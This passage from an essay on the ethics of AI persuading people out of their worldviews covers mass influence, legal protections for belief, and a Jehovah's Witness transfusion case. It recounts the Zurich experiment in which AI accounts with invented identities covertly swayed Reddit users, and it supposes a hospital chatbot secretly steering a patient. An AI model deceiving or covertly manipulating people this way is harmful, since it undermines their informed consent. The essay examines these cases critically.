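Flores makes a stronger claim about groups that the rest of society looks down on, arguing that their members can reasonably resist the available evidence because it may be biased against them. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that long-distance running was very dangerous for women, and since women couldn't enter races, there was little evidence to the contrary. A woman who refused to believe the experts would have been right, and Flores thinks her stubbornness would have been reasonable and not just lucky.

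Her argument doesn't imply that anyone has a right to be left alone, because the insurance works only if the groups keep arguing with each other. The danger comes from an arguer who persuades everyone. Suppose the best-supported answer is wrong on 5 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and nobody knows which five. If an AI persuades a town of 1,000 people to accept that answer every time, they will all be right about 95 questions, and nobody will be looking for the mistake in the other five. If 50 people reject that answer on each question, they will usually be wrong, but the right answer will always have someone to defend it.

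### One arguer and millions of listeners

Missionaries and broadcasters have long tried to persuade millions of people, but a missionary can speak to only a few at a time, and a broadcaster can't answer each listener's objections. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that new ideas have usually spread from some people to others. An AI that could persuade millions directly might change public opinion before political institutions could adapt. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has the most money, data and expertise in AI.

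Tadepalli's search for the effects of AI persuasion suggests that little of this has happened yet. But a shared bias could matter even if nobody is running a persuasion campaign. If 1,000 priests each misjudge a different question, their congregations can compare what they were told, whereas a single model's mistake misleads everyone who asks it that question. GPT-4o moved people in a pro-feminist direction even when Frantzi and colleagues gave it no position to defend. Anthropic's rules require Claude to be wary of nudging people, partly because one model's bias can affect so many of them.

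The two sides are also unequal within a single conversation. The AI may have a lot of information about the person, who can't see its instructions and often doesn't know who wrote them. Publishing the instructions and giving people several independent systems to consult would help, but an ordinary believer still wouldn't be the AI's equal in an argument. It would then matter a great deal whether the AI served that person's interests or somebody else's, just as it matters whose interests a surgeon serves.

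### What a believer may lose

A person who gives up a worldview may also lose friends, a marriage or their sense of purpose. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), an article about social media, argues that people are autonomous only if they act for reasons that fit their commitments and life plans. By that standard, even an entirely accurate argument could leave someone less able to run their own life, at least for a while. The churchgoer might lose her faith in an evening while she is still married to a religious man, works at the parish school and doesn't know what to tell her children.

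The research on people who have left Christianity doesn't show whether leaving is usually worth the losses, because it left out people who stayed because they expected to lose too much.

It can still be right to argue with her. Deciding on her behalf that she couldn't bear the truth would repeat David's mistake with Rebecca. But she will have to live with the consequences of any change of mind, so she has a strong claim to decide how fast the discussion goes. Before going further, a chatbot could ask her what would change in her life if she stopped believing. A friend who argued her out of her church could keep her company on the Sundays afterwards. A chatbot can do much less of this, which is a reason for it to press her less hard than a friend might.

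### The secret experiment on Reddit

Many of these objections are weaker if the person has agreed to have the argument, but it matters exactly what they agreed to. The best-known dispute about this concerns the University of Zurich's experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. According to The Decoder, AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments there over four months without the members' knowledge. The most successful comments, which the researchers had tailored to the person being answered, changed people's minds 18% of the time.

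Besides the rape victim and the trauma counsellor, the accounts' false identities included a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported. The researchers also lied in their instructions to the models, which claimed that the forum's users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to iAfrica.

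The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum on 26 April 2025. A coalition of technology researchers called the experiment unethical beyond question in Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. Reddit banned the accounts. It also issued formal legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

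Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study. The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) adds that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter reviews.

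The forum's members had asked people to challenge their views, so Tsai's worry about intrusion hardly applies. But they had not agreed to take part in research, to argue with an AI or to hear made-up life stories. The life stories did the most damage to rational persuasion, because a trauma counsellor's experience is evidence about trauma, and readers cannot properly assess that evidence when the counsellor is invented.

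In the researchers' defence, an experiment with labelled accounts couldn't have shown what a dishonest user of AI might achieve. But they could have recruited members for a study and told them that some replies might come from an AI, without saying which. That would have made the test a little less realistic. Costello and colleagues tested invented evidence on people who had signed a consent form warning that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims afterwards.

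### What the law protects

Inner belief is one of the few things human rights law protects absolutely, so no benefit to society can justify a breach. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both let states limit how people practise a religion, for example to protect public health, but never what they believe. Article 18 also forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have a religion or belief of their choice.

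Lawyers agree much less about what counts as a breach. Threatening someone until they renounce their faith clearly does, but ordinary argument does not. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated a Jehovah's Witness's religious freedom by convicting him for trying to convert a neighbour. The court held that freedom of religion includes, in principle, the right to try to convince other people. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it allowed Greece to punish air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. Persuasion that is lawful between equals can therefore be restricted when one person has power over the other. But these treaties bind states, and affect a company's chatbot only indirectly.

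Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies too. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

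The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't cover most of the ways an AI could change someone's worldview. Changing a person's beliefs is not banned unless it also distorts what they do, and a manipulative chatbot that does only slight harm is outside the ban. Honest argument is also allowed, even if the AI is superhuman at it, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, but it has no general rule that the AI must also tell them it is trying to change their minds.

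### A patient who refuses blood

Suppose a woman needs an operation in which she could lose a lot of blood. She is a Jehovah's Witness, and Witnesses believe the Bible's command to abstain from blood forbids transfusions. She is a competent adult, so in many countries her doctors would have to respect her decision to refuse one, even if it killed her. The hospital provides a chatbot to answer patients' questions.

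None of the philosophers above discusses this case, but their principles agree that the chatbot should explain how likely she is to need blood, how dangerous the operation would be without it, and what the alternatives are, such as collecting her own blood during surgery and returning it to her, which some Witnesses accept. She can't make an informed decision otherwise. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, so the chatbot should give her both figures.

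It must also avoid pressuring her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient gives in to keep on good terms with him. The bioethicists who devised the example call this manipulation, although the doctor hides nothing. A chatbot that sounded disappointed each time she said no would be manipulating her in the same way.

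The disagreements begin with religious doctrine. If the woman asks whether her church might have misread the Bible, the chatbot may tell her that most other Christians think the passage is about food, and explain how her church answers them. Tsai has little reason to object, since the woman invited the argument. Galley would object if the chatbot refused to answer her because someone at the hospital thought she couldn't cope.

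If she hasn't asked for it, an argument about scripture the night before surgery could easily meet all of Tsai's conditions. She has probably thought about the question for years, and the hospital would be telling her that she has thought about it badly, just when she depends on it. Mitchell and Douglas would add that a hospital's chatbot lacks the standing that a close friend or a member of her congregation might have. Galley would be more willing to allow the argument, provided the chatbot was tactful and took her replies seriously. The chatbot could satisfy both sides fairly well by asking once whether she would like to discuss the religious question, and dropping it if she said no.

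Now suppose the hospital presents the chatbot as a neutral companion for Bible study, while instructing it to steer her towards accepting blood. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation even if every sentence were true. The best argument for it is that it might save her life, and many philosophers accept that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong of manipulation. But manipulation is commonly thought to make consent invalid, so her doctors would be giving her a transfusion without valid consent. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions would not excuse the hospital either, because there are strong moral reasons against what it is doing. Article 5 might not help her, though, because a regulator would have to decide that receiving a life-saving treatment against her conscience was a significant harm.

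If the patient is a child of six, her parents' belief is the one that matters. Their refusal endangers someone else, so the hospital has more reason to argue with them, and to do so uninvited. It has no good reason to have the chatbot argue against the child's own faith. She can't yet weigh the arguments, and she would probably believe whatever an adult or chatbot told her confidently. In many countries a court can authorise the transfusion over the parents' objections. The doctors can then save the child without changing anyone's religion, which removes the best excuse for manipulating the parents.

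A girl of fifteen is a harder case. She may understand her faith as well as many adults do, and if she asks whether the doctrine is true, she deserves as honest an answer as the woman of forty does. But a court may overrule her refusal, and the chatbot should tell her this so that she doesn't think her life depends on the argument.
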